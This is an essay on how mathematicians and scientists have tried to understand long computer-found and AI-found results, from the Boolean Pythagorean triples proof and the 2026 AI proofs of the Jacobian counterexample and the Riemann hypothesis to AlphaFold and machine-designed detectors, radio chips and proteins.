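In September 2015 Terence Tao proved Erdős's conjecture for every limit, in a paper that other mathematicians could read. An online collaboration had shown in 2010 that it was enough to settle the problem for a special kind of list, in which the entry in position 6, for example, is the product of the entries in positions 2 and 3. Tao combined this with new results by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł about such lists. He did not find his proof by studying the 13-gigabyte computer proof.

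Tao's proof lets people understand why no endless list can stay within a limit of 2, but it does not explain why the longest list within that limit has exactly 1,160 entries. The computer search is still the only known proof of that number, and there may be no shorter one.

### The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest, as with 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is impossible. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured this way, but not the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

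Their proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. A person reading a thousand characters a minute without stopping would need about 380,000 years to finish it. A program checked every step. According to Yu and Jia, the check still takes about two days on a modern computing cluster.

Ten years later, nobody has explained the number 7,825, and there may well be no explanation shorter than the search. There is more likely to be a reason why no colouring can forever avoid Pythagorean triples whose three numbers share a colour, and people have found part of one. In 2023 Nikos Frantzikinakis, Oleksiy Klurman and Joel Moreira proved, without a computer search, that any colouring of the whole numbers with finitely many colours gives at least two members of some Pythagorean triple the same colour. Graham's problem requires all three to match.

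### Why people explained one result and not the others

All four proofs were too long for people to read, but length does not predict which results mathematicians would later explain. The Erdős proof is thousands of times as big as the Kepler proof without its data, yet the Erdős problem is the only one of the four with a general explanation. Mathematicians could explain it because they could connect it to a theory they were already developing for other reasons. Nobody has found such a connection for the four-colour theorem or Kepler's conjecture, even though both are general statements about infinitely many cases. Exact cut-offs such as 1,161 and 7,825 seem the least likely to be explained.

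A better proof also comes only if people keep working on the problem. One head of department refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He argued that no first-rate mathematician would now work on the problem, since they could no longer be the first to solve it, and that a decent proof might never come. He was wrong that good mathematicians would give up, but his worry was reasonable. Thurston recalled that his own early results on foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, drove people out of that field. He had proved theorems quickly without explaining the thinking behind them, and others concluded that nothing was left for them to do.

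People did not come to understand any of the four results by studying the computer's finished search. This is weak evidence about proofs by AI, because people designed these searches to go through cases, and a list of cases need not contain a new idea. Appel and Haken did learn from their computer at an earlier stage. By 1975 their program for building unavoidable lists was combining the tricks they had given it into strategies often cleverer than those they would have tried. They later dropped the program and finished that part of the proof by hand.

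## The AI proofs of 2026 and the work of understanding them

In earlier decades, people planned the long searches that computers ran, but in 2026 language models began to find the arguments themselves. Mathematicians have since been trying to learn from these arguments, with very uneven success.

The first solution to a well-known problem came on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős conjectured that, for points on a flat surface, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Noga Alon of Princeton called the problem arguably the best known in its branch of geometry (quoted in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). In *A historic day for mathematics*, the mathematician Romik (2026) expected people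 to remember the date as a milestone.

Larger results followed within months:

- On 20 July Alpöge announced that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem from 1939.
- On 23 August he announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which roughly means that people can do calculus with complex numbers everywhere on it.
- On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds.
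- On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, including a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis.
- On 20 November Alpöge announced the proof of the full hypothesis. The same day he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which a calm fluid reaches infinite speed with nothing pushing it from outside.

Reports disagree about the size of the October release. Understanding AI counts 706 results, Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026) counts 722 papers, and Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* counts 377 results. The last figure may be lower because several papers can deal with the same problem. Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* reports that some of the papers later needed correcting or withdrawing.

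At least one of these approaches began with people. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Buckmaster and Alpöge's work on fluids followed a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started.

### A counterexample that people explained within a day

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map is locally invertible if knowing where a point ended up and roughly where it started is always enough to work out exactly where it started. The conjecture was that a locally invertible polynomial map never sends two different points to the same place.

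Claude's counterexample is a map that turns three numbers into three others. It sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can confirm with a little arithmetic. A standard calculation shows that the map is also locally invertible. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle on the day of the announcement. They note that the announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

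Checking the map did not explain why such a thing exists. The calculation for local invertibility gives a polynomial that could have about 1,300 terms besides its constant, and all of them have to vanish. The map has far fewer coefficients to adjust, so Tao thought it looked like a massive miracle. By the next day mathematicians had explained most of the miracle, and he wrote up a version with little specialised algebra in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new:

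1. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. For example, x − 1 times x² − 5x + 6 is x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6.
2. This cubic is zero at 1, 2 and 3, so it is also x − 2 times x² − 4x + 3, and x − 3 times x² − 3x + 2. Three different pairs have the same product, and the product alone cannot tell you which pair you started with.
3. But if you know roughly which pair you started with, you can recover it exactly. Suppose the zeros of the cubic are now 1.01, 2 and 3, and the linear factor was close to x − 1. It must be x − 1.01. This works as long as the linear factor and the quadratic one do not share a zero.
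4. Doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the product unchanged. Tao removes this ambiguity by fixing the value of a quantity called the resultant at 1. The resultant is zero only when the factors share a zero, so fixing it at 1 also guarantees the condition in step 3.
5. The pairs that remain form a curved four-dimensional space, whereas the conjecture is about ordinary flat space. Tao therefore keeps only a three-dimensional slice of them. There are essentially three kinds of slice, and one kind turns out to be ordinary three-dimensional space in disguise.

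In ordinary coordinates on that slice, multiplication is essentially Claude's map. The 1,300 terms vanish because people can recover a polynomial's factors when they already know roughly what those factors are.

Tao had a calculation showing that this kind of slice is flat, but no fully satisfying geometric reason why. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explained which terms appear in the map but treated its coefficients as an open problem. That seems too pessimistic, since Tao's construction also produces the coefficients.

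This case is good evidence for the argument from time. People had failed to find the example for 87 years, and once they had it, they understood most of why it works in about a day. However, the example fits in three lines and uses mathematics close to school algebra, so it was about as easy to study as a machine's discovery could be.

### Forty-nine pages and half a page

The October release included a harder test. In 1859 Riemann showed that how the primes are distributed depends on the zeros of the zeta function. The zeros that matter are points in a vertical strip of the plane, between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the strip's middle line, at 1/2. The further a zero is from that line, the larger the error can be in the usual estimate of the number of primes up to a given size.

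Before October, mathematicians knew only that the zeros stay away from the edges of the strip by a margin that narrows higher up. OpenAI's model proved that the margin never shrinks below a fixed width, a result called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Infobae compares the strip to a road with eight equal lanes, where no car uses the two outermost lanes.

The difference between the two hypotheses is large. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes up to 10²⁴. Apart from slowly growing factors, the new result limits the error in estimating this number to about 10²¹, while the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10¹². Even so, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that in a sense most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told Roberts that a human who proved the weaker hypothesis would instantly have earned a Fields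 Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

Radziwiłł also described OpenAI's papers on it as horribly written and said that any journal would reject them at once. Superinteressante reports that a few weeks later he had summarised the argument of a 49-page paper in half a page, but Hindustan Times gives the paper's length as 199 pages. There may have been two papers, since *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) mentions one manuscript that keeps the zeros to the left of 7/8 and another with the weaker bound of 11/12.

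The half-page summary for a specialist presumably relies on theorems its readers already know, and it is not a complete proof. Radziwiłł was also unusually well prepared, because the work drew on techniques he and Alexander Dunn had developed earlier. Still, the summary shows that someone like him could understand the idea without most of the 49 pages.

Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford judged that the proof uses many things people had toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. In Boden's terms, this is combination and exploration. Keating's judgment also fits the history of the older computer proofs, where people explained the one result they could connect to a theory they were already developing.

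### The Riemann hypothesis, day by day

Alpöge's four-page note of 20 November includes a timeline of his work with Claude. The timeline starts on 6 October with OpenAI's release. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the breakthrough came on 15 November, when Alpöge and Claude combined several methods. A day later they had a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which also covers related functions that describe, for example, how many primes end in 7.

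Alpöge chose the approach and worked from a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps. Alpöge warned in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in those steps and that his summary of them might make no sense.

He posted 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files instead of a paper. He also said in his note that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and many newspapers repeated that figure.

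On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. They and Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had checked three things:

- They checked that the theorem was the right one. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe as part of a larger project on the zeta function. Alpöge's theorem matched it, so neither he nor Claude had chosen the wording. Sutherland also looked at whether the theorem leads to other known forms of the hypothesis, which is a way to catch a mistake in the definition itself.
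- They checked that nobody had slipped in an assumption. The proof uses only the three axioms that are standard in Lean.
- They checked every step with several independent programs. One of these, nanoda, took about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, about three. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that con-leche and a third program, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

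Dozens of people also rebuilt the whole library without errors, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped check the proof, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians knew it was correct but did not know what the proof was.

By 22 November, Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had finished a second version of a guide to the proof, written with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It was 265 pages long, and one central step still depended on 13 statements that the guide did not prove.

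The next day Alpöge said that the 250,000-page figure had been a joke. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes him saying that he finds large numbers extremely funny and had not expected people to take this one literally. He had not wanted to attach a poor AI-written text to such a famous problem. He also conceded that the Lean code was full of garbage, and he expected much of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

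He was soon proved right about the code. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two rewrites they had made with Claude, Techno-Science (2026) reports. One has about 76,000 lines, and the other, which is meant for human readers, has about 300,000. Both prove the same theorems as the original, and Rubinstein finished checking the shorter one the next day.

On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to another family of functions. Its version assumes three outside theorems, and according to Root.cz someone still had to confirm that their statements in the code match those in the literature. Applying an idea to a new problem is one sign of understanding it, but Axiom builds AI systems for mathematics, so the extension may be weak evidence that people understood the method.

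Two much longer expositions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, had also appeared by the start of December. AI systems wrote large parts of both, and no one had reviewed either in full. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, but first requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, so its decision is still a long way off.

### What people can say about the argument

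Alpöge calls the proof a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov worked on a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers and the task is to show that certain equations do not have too many solutions. He built a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 12, for example, has at most 12 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero three times over at each solution, there can be at most four solutions.

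Mathematicians use derivatives to find repeated zeros, because the derivative is also zero at a repeated zero. Whole numbers have no derivatives, and Alpöge wrote that this was the obstacle to using Stepanov's argument on the original problem, since the argument seemed to require something like differentiating whole numbers.

Root.cz summarises an analysis in which Rubinstein breaks the new argument into 15 steps. One central idea is to build objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. In a much simpler example, a whole number that can be halved ten times without a remainder is either 0 or at least 1,024 in size, so if its size is also less than 1,000, it must be 0. In the Riemann proof, a far more elaborate conflict between divisibility and size leads to estimates with the exponent 1/2, which is where the middle line of the strip comes from.

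The objects come from elliptic curves, which are curves given by certain cubic equations, and from theta functions, which are infinite sums with a great deal of symmetry. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another. Ideas from the simpler version of the problem led Alpöge and Claude to try chaining theta lifts together, with each lift corresponding to one repetition of a zero. In the note, which Zvi reproduces, Alpöge singles out Claude's suggestion that the chain should have √X lifts for primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error in counting those primes is also at most roughly √X, and Alpöge remarked that in hindsight the length could hardly have been anything else.

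This outline makes the strategy fairly clear, but it does not explain why the chain of lifts behaves as the proof requires. Rubinstein's 13 unproved statements are part of what it leaves unexplained. Lean has confirmed that a complete argument exists, but in December people lacked a version of those parts that a specialist could follow.

It is also unclear how new the ideas are. Keating's first impression was that the proof uses "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann result. Alpöge thought one of the ideas in his simpler version of the problem was new and shocking. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to tell how much of the proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much was existing technique. The mathematician Filippo Nuccio said the proof seemed to contain practically all the number theory of the past 50 years.

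In a March interview Tao had said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. A link between counting primes and long chains of theta lifts may be such a connection. If the proof needs only existing tools, mathematicians underestimated what those tools could do.

A person may produce a different proof. Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University released a 940-page manuscript in which his colleague Alessandro Masullo tries to prove the generalised hypothesis without AI. Many specialists are withholding judgement because an earlier attempt by Masullo failed. According to Zvi, Masullo says the manuscript is far from ready.

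### Comparing lengths fairly

The Riemann proof looked incomprehensible in large part because of its 17 million lines. The best way to judge that length is to compare it with other formal proofs of the same kind.

| Formal proof | Lines of Lean | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude's first version | 13 million | about 10.5 million without automatically generated filler |
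| Riemann hypothesis, original | 17.4 million | all files |
| Riemann hypothesis, readable rewrite | about 300,000 | the version meant for people |
| Riemann hypothesis, compact rewrite | about 76,000 | no comments or blank lines |

Specialists have understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s. Anthropic reports that when Claude formalized it in Lean in August 2026, the result had 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude's first version of the Riemann proof is only about a third longer than that, so its length is not evidence that people can't understand the proof.

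The compact rewrite is about 230 times shorter than the original, though part of the difference may arise because its line count leaves out comments and blank lines. At one line a second, which is faster than anyone can follow Lean, the original would take more than six months to read, the readable version about three and a half days, and the compact one about 21 hours. The version for human readers is four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest text is not the easiest to understand.

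Masullo's 940 pages should likewise be compared with the two long expositions of the Riemann proof, which are of the same order of length. If the expositions are accurate, the AI proof, written in ordinary mathematical language, is about as long as a human attempt at the same theorem. That is still far too long for most mathematicians to read, but much shorter than 250,000 pages.

Alpöge expects the argument to shrink much further. He wrote that the Riemann hypothesis "should be easy" and that any real difficulty in proving it means mathematicians have set up their subject badly. Nobody knows whether he is right. The proof of the four-colour theorem also got shorter, but it did not become easy in fifty years.

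### Two reasons for not understanding a proof

For about a year and a half before the announcement, an interviewer had been asking mathematicians how they would feel about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean had verified and no human could understand. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises their answers. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said that people might fail to understand such a proof because it was badly explained or because it was too complicated for anyone to get through in a lifetime. If it was too complicated, he thought mathematicians would be surer of something they already believed and would carry on much as before. If it was badly explained, he thought many people would work on it, and AI could help them.

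Much of the difficulty so far comes from bad explanation. In five days the formal proof shrank from a length no one could read to one that a determined specialist might. Some part may still stay hard for another reason, such as a concept that people find difficult to form, but nobody has reported finding such a part.

The others disagreed about how much an unreadable proof would be worth. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis 20 billion tokens long (tokens are the small units of text that language models use) would not be a proof for him if nobody could read it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, thought a well-checked proof would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first. He expected researchers to divide it up and study one part at a time.

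Ellenberg and de Moura could agree on every fact about such a proof. Ellenberg was saying what he wants a proof for, much as Thurston did about the four-colour theorem. De Moura was making a prediction, which has held up fairly well so far, since Rubinstein and the others have been working through the proof in pieces. But a community that divides the work this way could end up with an expert on each of the 15 steps and nobody who sees why the whole argument works.

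Kontorovich said that he does mathematics because he wants to understand. If an AI produced an enormous proof, he would ask it how it had solved the problem. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind hoped that AI would become better than people at explaining proofs as well as finding them. Language models had already patiently explained to him things in his own field that he did not know.

Some mathematicians now work roughly as Kontorovich and Brown suggest. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales starts by asking a machine for the new ideas and the general picture, rather than by reading the AI-written papers, and then tries to fill in the details himself. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the Jacobian counterexample and to check some of his calculations.

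On their own, the models have explained their results poorly. In August, Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine spent two hours on a paper by Claude about a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, then gave up because the paper was too complicated and "not human". The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid had similar complaints about the nearly 100-page paper on the six-dimensional sphere, Quanta Magazine reports. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medallist, found one of ChatGPT's arguments rather long-winded and had to ask for a new version written as an ordinary paper.

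These complaints are mostly about the writing, which may well improve. A deeper problem is that Lean does not check explanations. A model could describe a correct proof convincingly but present the wrong idea as the important one. Readers would find out only when they tried to use that idea on another problem.

### What a finished proof leaves out

At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Tao divided mathematical work into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and building it into theory and teaching. He thought AI and Lean speed up the first two stages but cannot manage the other three alone. The Riemann proof had been generated by 16 November and verified by 21 November. In early December mathematicians were partway through explaining it.

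In November 2025, a year before the proof, Tao described part of what can be lost when a machine finds a proof. In a discussion on the Lean community's forum, preserved in the Zulip Chat Archive's *Discussion* (2025), he pointed out that mathematicians looking for a proof try different strategies, compare them with earlier work and learn from the ones that fail. Some of this shows in the finished paper, for example in the order of the argument or the choice of notation. He said a machine's proof can be entirely correct and still lack this "penumbra" of insight.

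Eric Vergo replied that machines could do better than people here, because everything a language model writes on the way to a proof can be saved and searched, while chalkboards get erased and people forget. Tao said this matched his experience. He had been using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by repeated trial, and had sometimes found its intermediate attempts more interesting than its results. Timothy Chow, a mathematician, warned that a record of every wrong turn can make an argument harder to follow.

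AI can therefore produce the penumbra too, but somebody has to keep the records, publish them and work out what they show. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarises a post from early September 2026 in which Tao described how this could go wrong. In his example, a company technically solves the Navier–Stokes problem through an enormous search but keeps the process private, so mathematics gains almost nothing.

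In the same forum discussion, Joseph Myers described a problem that saved records would not fix. An AI system may write a thousand good proofs using awkward definitions without ever reporting that they are awkward. When people build a library of mathematics, they learn from the inconvenience that they should have set up the definitions differently. Better definitions are a large part of what mathematicians mean by theory, and several people who spoke to Understanding AI doubted that AI would be good at it. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July and then joined OpenAI's safety team, did not share their doubt. He recalled that people had also said AI would never do mathematics, and later that it would never do research.

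If Tsimerman is right, AI may eventually do good work at all five of Tao's stages. People would still have to do the learning themselves to understand what it wrote.

Mathematicians also disagree about whether Alpöge should have published when he did. Brian Conrad of Stanford told the New York Times that it was outrageous to release a proof he did not fully understand. Radziwiłł said that mathematics aims to answer "why?" and that this proof does not answer it at all, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge. He compared the proof to a book that Alpöge had found and taken off the shelf in a library of every possible book, Hindustan Times reports. "Now the work on RH can begin," he wrote. The release led to the shorter versions and Rubinstein's guide within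 two weeks, which supports Calegari's view.

### More results than readers

The Riemann proof got this attention because it is the most famous result of the year. Most of the papers in OpenAI's October release will get much less. Even if people could understand any one of them, they may not have time to understand them all.

If a specialist needs three months, on average, to digest one paper, the 722 papers would take about 180 years of work. If 1,000 mathematicians each gave a tenth of their time, they would supply 100 years of work a year and finish in less than two years.

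Suppose a batch of the same size arrives every month. Each year's papers would take about 2,170 years of work to digest, and the same readers could digest fewer than one in twenty. After ten years, clearing the backlog would take them another two centuries. If AI explanations made the work ten times faster, they could digest nearly half of the papers. But if the number of papers then doubled every year, that gain would be gone in a little over three years.

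These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats every paper as a separate task. In practice, dozens of results may depend on one new idea, and a person who understands that idea will find the results easy. Many results may also not be worth anyone's time. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* points out that AI could produce hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem, which would add very little to what people know. It argues that mathematicians should get more credit for judging which questions and answers matter, and less for the number of results they produce.

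A further objection is that no one can keep up with the mathematics people already publish, and some papers have hardly any readers. But a paper by a person normally starts with at least one human who understands it, its author, while an AI-written paper may start with none. The mathematician who wrote about the October release in Nautilus (2026) said that most of the 722 papers are not understandable to a human mathematician. Radziwiłł's half page suggests that this is too strong, at least when a suitable specialist studies a paper.

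The argument from volume shows that many true results could stay unexplained in practice, perhaps for good, even if people could understand any one of them. It gives no reason to think that any particular result is beyond understanding in principle. People can also choose what to study first, and how quickly they took up the Riemann proof suggests that they will soon get to the results they care about most.

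How many people do this work depends partly on what mathematicians are rewarded for. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports a lecture at Caltech on 9 October in which Tao argued that pushing only for more solved problems was now actively harmful to the subject. Doctoral students have traditionally earned their degrees by proving something new. The mathematician in Nautilus writes that many colleagues now want students to show that they can understand a solution and explain it to others.

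An important idea is harder to plan for when it is in a paper that nobody thinks to open. In *Terence Tao*, an interview from March 2026, Patel and Tao discussed how anyone would notice a new unifying concept among many poor AI-written papers. Radziwiłł knew to look at the quasi-Riemann paper because its title named a famous problem, but a paper introducing a concept that nobody had thought of before would have no such title.

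## Predictions and designs in the natural sciences

While mathematicians need a proof to settle a question, biologists can check a predicted molecule by measuring a real one. If the two agree, others can use the prediction even though nobody can explain it. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which biologists have relied on for years.

### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds. Most chains fold within seconds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that shapes had been measured for about 100,000 proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

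AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence. It gets much of its information from related sequences, mostly from other species, which it uses to find positions that tend to change together during evolution. Two such positions probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. The network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and revises it 48 times. Many of these revisions consider three amino acids at a time, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. A final stage turns the table into a three-dimensional structure.

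AlphaFold's main test came in 2020, in a contest where teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is. King (2026) reports in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that AlphaFold's public database now covers more than 200 million proteins.

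### What AlphaFold leaves out

In *How Do Proteins Fold?*, Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) divide the folding problem into three questions: how a protein's sequence encodes its fold, how the chain reaches that fold, and whether people can predict the final shape from the sequence. They think AlphaFold has largely answered the third question but explains little about the other two.

Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in the 1960s that a protein chain has too many possible shapes to find its folded one by trying them all. If each of 100 amino acids could sit in just three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, and trying ten trillion a second would take about 10²⁷ years. Proteins must therefore have some way of avoiding most of the possibilities, and biologists disagree about what it is.

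On the funnel account, a protein chain can start folding almost anywhere and reach its final shape by a huge number of routes, because shapes closer to the final one generally have lower energy. On the foldon account, groups of about 20 to 30 amino acids fold one after another in a fixed order. In experiments on the proteins cytochrome c and ribonuclease H, the groups folded in a definite order, which favours the foldon account, but biologists have tested only a few proteins this way.

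AlphaFold's steps can't settle the dispute, because while it builds a structure, it treats the amino acids as separate floating pieces and often breaks the chain, which a real protein cannot do as it folds. Understanding how proteins fold also matters for medicine, because the final shape does not show biologists why a particular mutation makes a protein misfold, or at what point the folding goes wrong.

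### Looking for principles inside the network

Researchers have since looked for principles of folding in what these networks learned. *Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) studied three folding networks, one a close copy of AlphaFold. In all three, the early stages pass along chemical information such as electric charge, and the later stages work out distances. The researchers changed the networks' internal numbers to represent two neighbouring coils as having opposite charges. In many cases the networks then predicted a hairpin, two strands lying side by side, in place of the coils.

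In *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, Mehta (2026) gradually weakened AlphaFold's weights and observed how the predicted structures broke down. For ubiquitin, a small and very well-studied protein, the contacts broke in the order that decades of experiments had established. Random changes of the same size produced only broken structures. AlphaFold was trained to predict finished shapes, but it seems to have also learned something about their stability.

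The method did less well on two other proteins. One, KaiB, switches between two shapes, and none of five versions of AlphaFold predicted the shape that the program normally misses. The other has no fixed shape, and each version gave a different prediction for it.

These studies are good evidence that the networks have learned some real chemistry and physics. But biologists already knew that opposite charges help hold hairpins together and in what order ubiquitin's contacts break. Neither study supplies the missing rules that connect a sequence to its fold.

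Protein folding may have no simple rules to find. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) suggests that physics has simple laws partly because physicists can often treat effects at different scales separately. Where they can't, an accurate prediction without an explanation may be the best anyone can hope for. The paper leaves open whether scales can be separated in protein folding.

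Folding might be harder to understand in proteins than in RNA, a related kind of chain molecule. RNA's building blocks pair up by simple rules, and the pairs form local structures that account for most of the energy, so people can work out the fold in stages. They can't separate the stages this way in a protein, because whether a stretch of chain forms a stable coil depends strongly on what surrounds it in the finished shape. However, if the foldon account is right, there could be simpler rules for whole groups of amino acids, which experiments that change one amino acid at a time would have missed.

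### Detector designs that people worked out

Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space, produced, for example, when black holes collide. The LIGO detectors in the United States find them by sending laser light down two four-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms slightly, which changes the light that comes back.

*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025) used a computer to search for better detector layouts. The search began with a grid of mirrors and beam splitters that contains a vast number of possible detectors. Making a mirror perfectly transparent, for example, is the same as removing it. The computer could therefore choose a layout by adjusting up to a few hundred numbers.

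Their program started from thousands of settings, adjusted them wherever this improved the simulated detector, and removed parts that made no difference. It used about 1.5 million processor-hours. People did not at first understand the designs it found, even though the search did not depend on a neural network that nobody could interpret.

The team compared the designs with Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors. They first had a computer optimise Voyager's settings for each task, so any design that still beat it must have had a better layout. More than 50 designs beat it. The best one for studying the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. It could detect the same event from 4.1 times as far away in every direction, so it would cover about 69 times the volume of space.

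The physicists simplified three designs and explained how they work. In LIGO, one laser feeds both arms through a beam splitter at the corner. In most of the machine's designs they examined, each arm has its own laser, and the light leaves the corner in two directions. With the lasers exactly out of step, the laser light in the two outputs has opposite signs, but the gravitational-wave signal has the same sign in both. A mirror over one output therefore makes the laser light cancel and the signals add at the other.

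The design for detecting supernovae uses mirrors that weigh only 10 grams, so the light can move them. This amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise. Physicists already knew about this effect, called an optical spring, but the design uses a more general form of it.

The neutron-star design was the least intuitive of the three. The team gave up half of its sensitivity to get a simpler version, so their explanation may not cover everything that made the original so good. They published the whole collection for other physicists to study.

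Krenn and colleagues tested the designs only in simulation, and understanding helped them find two problems that a high score in the simulation would not have revealed. They scored each detector at 100 frequencies. With fewer, the program tended to find useless detectors sensitive at exactly those frequencies and almost no others. They also found that the simplified designs with very short cavities would have far too much heat noise, and had to adjust them again.

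### Radio chips that work but look random

Wireless chips contain small metal patterns that split, filter and combine signals. Engineers usually start from a regular template, such as a coil, and adjust its dimensions. In 2024 Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University and colleagues in India let a computer choose the whole pattern. Even a grid of 16 by 16 squares, each either metal or empty, allows about 10⁷⁷ patterns.

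The group trained a neural network on simulated patterns until it could quickly predict how a new pattern would affect a signal. A search program then used these predictions to look for patterns with the properties an engineer had specified, which took minutes. The group also built and measured circuits with such patterns, including an amplifier that works over an unusually wide range of frequencies.

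The patterns look random, and Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand them. He also warned that some machine designs have faults that human engineers still need to correct. The physics is well understood, since the equations for electric and magnetic fields are more than 150 years old and a simulator can apply them to any pattern. But nobody can look at a pattern and say why the metal is where it is, and there may be no explanation much shorter than the simulation.

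### OpenAI's protein designs

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose language models could design proteins. The main task was to design small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a larger one, as a drug might. GPT-6.2 wrote code that generated three-dimensional shapes for five targets. A specialised program then proposed amino-acid sequences for these shapes, and other specialised programs helped choose which candidates to make.

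The laboratory company Onava tested 322 candidate proteins, and 35 (about 11%) attached to their targets. One target accounted for 18 of the successes and another for only one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). A specialised design program, RFdiffusion, had a higher success rate in its original study, though such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs before testing them.

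Scientists disagree about what the model has learned. In another experiment, the model wrote the protein sequences itself and produced two for one new shape that differed at 44 positions. Both proteins showed signs of attaching, which OpenAI takes as evidence that the model does more than memorise. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists still suspect part of the success comes from reproducing training data.

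The models are also much worse than a specialised program at AlphaFold's task of predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's internal model averaged 0.38 and the specialised program 0.93, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*.

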